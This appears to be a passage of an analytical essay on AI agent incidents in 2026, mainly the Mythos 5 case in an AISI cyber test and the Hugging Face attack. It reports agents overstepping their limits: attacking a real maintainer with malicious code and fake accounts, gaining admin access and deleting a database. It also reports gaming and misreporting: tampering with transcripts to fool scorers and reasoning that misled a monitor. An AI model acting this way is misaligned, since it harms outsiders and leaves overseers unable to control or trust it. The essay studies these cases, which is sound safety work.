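The main uncertainty in the British incident was what the model believed. Mythos 5 had to retrieve a flag from a simulated network, but AISI had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst of them, it submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. It referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI's researchers still could not tell when the model had understood that its actions were real. If it took the maintainer for part of the exercise, it resembled the man who ran over his uncle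 without knowing that the victim was his uncle.

To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). During long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. They edited the summary from just before the attack, making up to 16 changes that stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, and separately asked it questions about the maintainer.

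After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. It still attacked in every observed run, even after all 16 edits. An honest mistake is therefore a poor explanation. If the model had attacked only because it thought nobody real was involved, correcting that belief should have stopped it.

The researchers then added a section to the summary that said DO NOT ATTACK. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which Järviniemi and colleagues find concerning. The 22 runs without an attack are just as notable, because they show that a plain prohibition made a large difference after facts about the victim had made no visible one.

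Five other models also often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what models said and what they did in three models, all Anthropic's.

Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so the file isn't evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and found that Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model they compared. All of them supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. The researchers call this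 "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it arose because training favoured completing tasks, though they describe their evidence for that cause as indirect.

A strong expectation of being in a simulation could produce much the same pattern. Security exercises usually do take place in simulations, and a model that expected one might explain away contrary evidence whatever the task required. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by giving the model a task it can complete only if the maintainer is real. A model with a fixed expectation would keep concluding that he was simulated, while one whose reasoning served the task would start to produce bad arguments that he was real.

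The replays also show no sign that Mythos 5 wanted to hurt the maintainer. An investigator could test for that by giving the model the flag and seeing whether the attack stopped.

### From behaviour to character

The press drew conclusions about the model's character. The headline of Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) suggests an attacker that considered its victim's suffering and was unmoved. In the replays, only 11–57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people. A model may have considered harm without writing about it, but the transcripts mostly show a failure to consider the victim, which is a different fault from cruelty.

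After reviewing similar incidents in its own tests, Anthropic identified two recurring problems: biased reasoning about whether the model was on the real internet, and "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Recklessness is a character trait, as mercilessness is, but it lets us make a more specific prediction, that the agent should do less damage when the safe route to its goal is also the easy one.

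Headlines show how editors presented an incident, but they don't show what readers believed. A useful survey would ask people separately what the agent was trying to do, why, what sort of thing it is, and who should be held responsible. Someone could accept everything in the "no mercy" headline and still hold AISI responsible for leaving the internet connected.

### The warning from ape-language research

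A year earlier, other researchers at AISI had warned against reading too much into AI behaviour. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Scheming here means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people intended. The researchers argue that the ape research attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too heavily on anecdote and description, and lacked a strong theory. In the best-known case, the psychologist Herbert Terrace had a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky taught to sign, and later concluded from video recordings that Nim was largely imitating his teachers. A chatbot that apologises on request may also be imitating people.

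Parts of METR's investigation are open to this criticism. Software selected many of the anecdotes, and the talk of sacrifice and the "collective" comes from the agents' own text. METR also had no comparison group, such as agents that knew they could pass by submitting the flag. If such agents had left Hugging Face alone, METR's account of the motive would have much stronger support.

The best reply to Summerfield and colleagues is that experiments can answer much of their objection. Järviniemi and colleagues changed the information given to a model, counted how often it attacked, and repeated the procedure with other models. Their most important result is the gap between what Mythos 5 wrote and what it did, so the finding does not depend on believing what the model wrote. Ward and colleagues offer a definition of intention that an experiment could prove wrong in a given case. This work is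 more an example of what Summerfield and colleagues asked for than a refutation, since they wanted research on scheming to continue with more rigor.

Refusing to attribute any aim to an agent also causes problems, because it makes the agent's next step harder to predict. An observer who thought "it is trying to get its code accepted" would have expected some kind of pressure on the maintainer, and fake accounts did then appear. Someone who saw each step as an unrelated output would have had no reason to expect the next one. Dennett justifies the intentional stance by its usefulness for prediction, and that justification applies better to these agents than to a ranking formula.

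### Standards that do not depend on the agent's motive

Courts and regulators can often avoid this debate. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin point out that laws requiring proof of intention could let people escape liability by acting through software that has none. They would instead use objective standards, which compare what someone did with what reasonable care required, whatever that person was thinking.

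By that standard, the relevant question about Replit's agent is why it had permission to delete a live database when its instructions were to change nothing, not whether it panicked. In the Mythos 5 case, AISI had turned on internet access, switched off the usual cybersecurity safeguards and, according to Axios, not told the models to stay off the internet. AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. By directing attention to such choices, a standard of care could reduce the blame leakage that Nguyen and colleagues found among mock jurors.

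California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack relies partly on this kind of argument. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on 16 November 2026. He alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and calls the company a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from practices he considers risky. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices.

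Bonta alleges in his complaint that OpenAI's models cheat and try to deceive the systems that monitor them. A court can decide whether OpenAI took enough care without deciding why the models do this, whether to get answers or to get information about the scorer. It will still have to consider what OpenAI knew, so the dispute over state of mind will be about the company rather than the agents. The company's staff can testify, and a court can demand their messages.

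METR's chronology suggests what such evidence might include. OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training from May. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to an internal system, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI paused some of its evaluations, made repairs and approved a restart on 7 July. The agents behind the Hugging Face attack began running that evening. Anyone who knew all this could have foreseen that agents would find one another again, though it is less clear that they could have foreseen an attack on another company. What OpenAI's staff could have foreseen depends largely on how much they knew before the restart.

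The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta called the attack one of "80 known incidents", and that OpenAI objected to being singled out for a problem facing "every major AI lab". That may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it is an awkward answer to the charge that the attack was foreseeable, because a careful laboratory would plan for a problem that every laboratory knows about.

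### Logs and replays

An objective standard still requires evidence of what happened, and agents can interfere with that evidence. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its data showed a clear interest in tampering with transcripts. In the cases METR saw, the stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer, not people, but a faked entry also misleads a human investigator. Companies therefore need to keep logs where agents cannot reach them.

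Logs that include an agent's reasoning can also lead a monitor to pass actions it should flag. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitoring software would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's bad arguments made its actions look justified. A monitor that checked whether the target was on an approved list would not have had to evaluate those arguments.

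Replays require access to the model. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal OpenAI model that METR could not query because OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and restricted it after the incident. The precaution was sensible, but it prevented METR from telling those agents how the scorer really worked and seeing whether they still attacked. OpenAI also set the period that METR could investigate and could redact non-public information. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

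METR wants researchers to establish much more than this in future investigations. The Decoder reports that METR's list includes whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedy deals with the cause. Applying a standard of care cannot answer these questions, because they concern what the agent will do next.

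### When the goal still matters

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated security challenges. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the reasons stated in the runs that stopped short of an attack.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
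| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect records, so a regulator who counted only harmful acts would treat them alike. But if the models' stated reasons are accurate, GPT-5.5 might attack once the obstacles were gone. Those reasons come from the models' own text, so they are only hypotheses, which an evaluator could test by removing the obstacles and running the challenge again.

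A model may also hold back because it suspects a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that someone was testing its alignment (whether it respects the limits people set) in only 2% of runs. Newer Anthropic models, which attacked far less, raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say whether these models have become safer or better at recognising tests. An agent that only wants to pass a test will behave like one that respects limits until it believes that nobody is testing it. GPT-6 Astra's 32% may instead overstate what it would do on the real internet, because it wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated.

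Knowing an agent's goal also affects the choice of remedy. The replays suggest that clearer information would not have been enough for Mythos 5, although it would have been if the model had honestly mistaken a real person for a simulated one. An explicit prohibition did much more. The Hugging Face agents already had a way to produce the answers but, as they saw it, no way to pass an impossible task. A company could address that by removing such tasks or by giving credit to an agent that reports one. The usual reading of the incident as theft would instead lead the company to guard its answer keys more closely.
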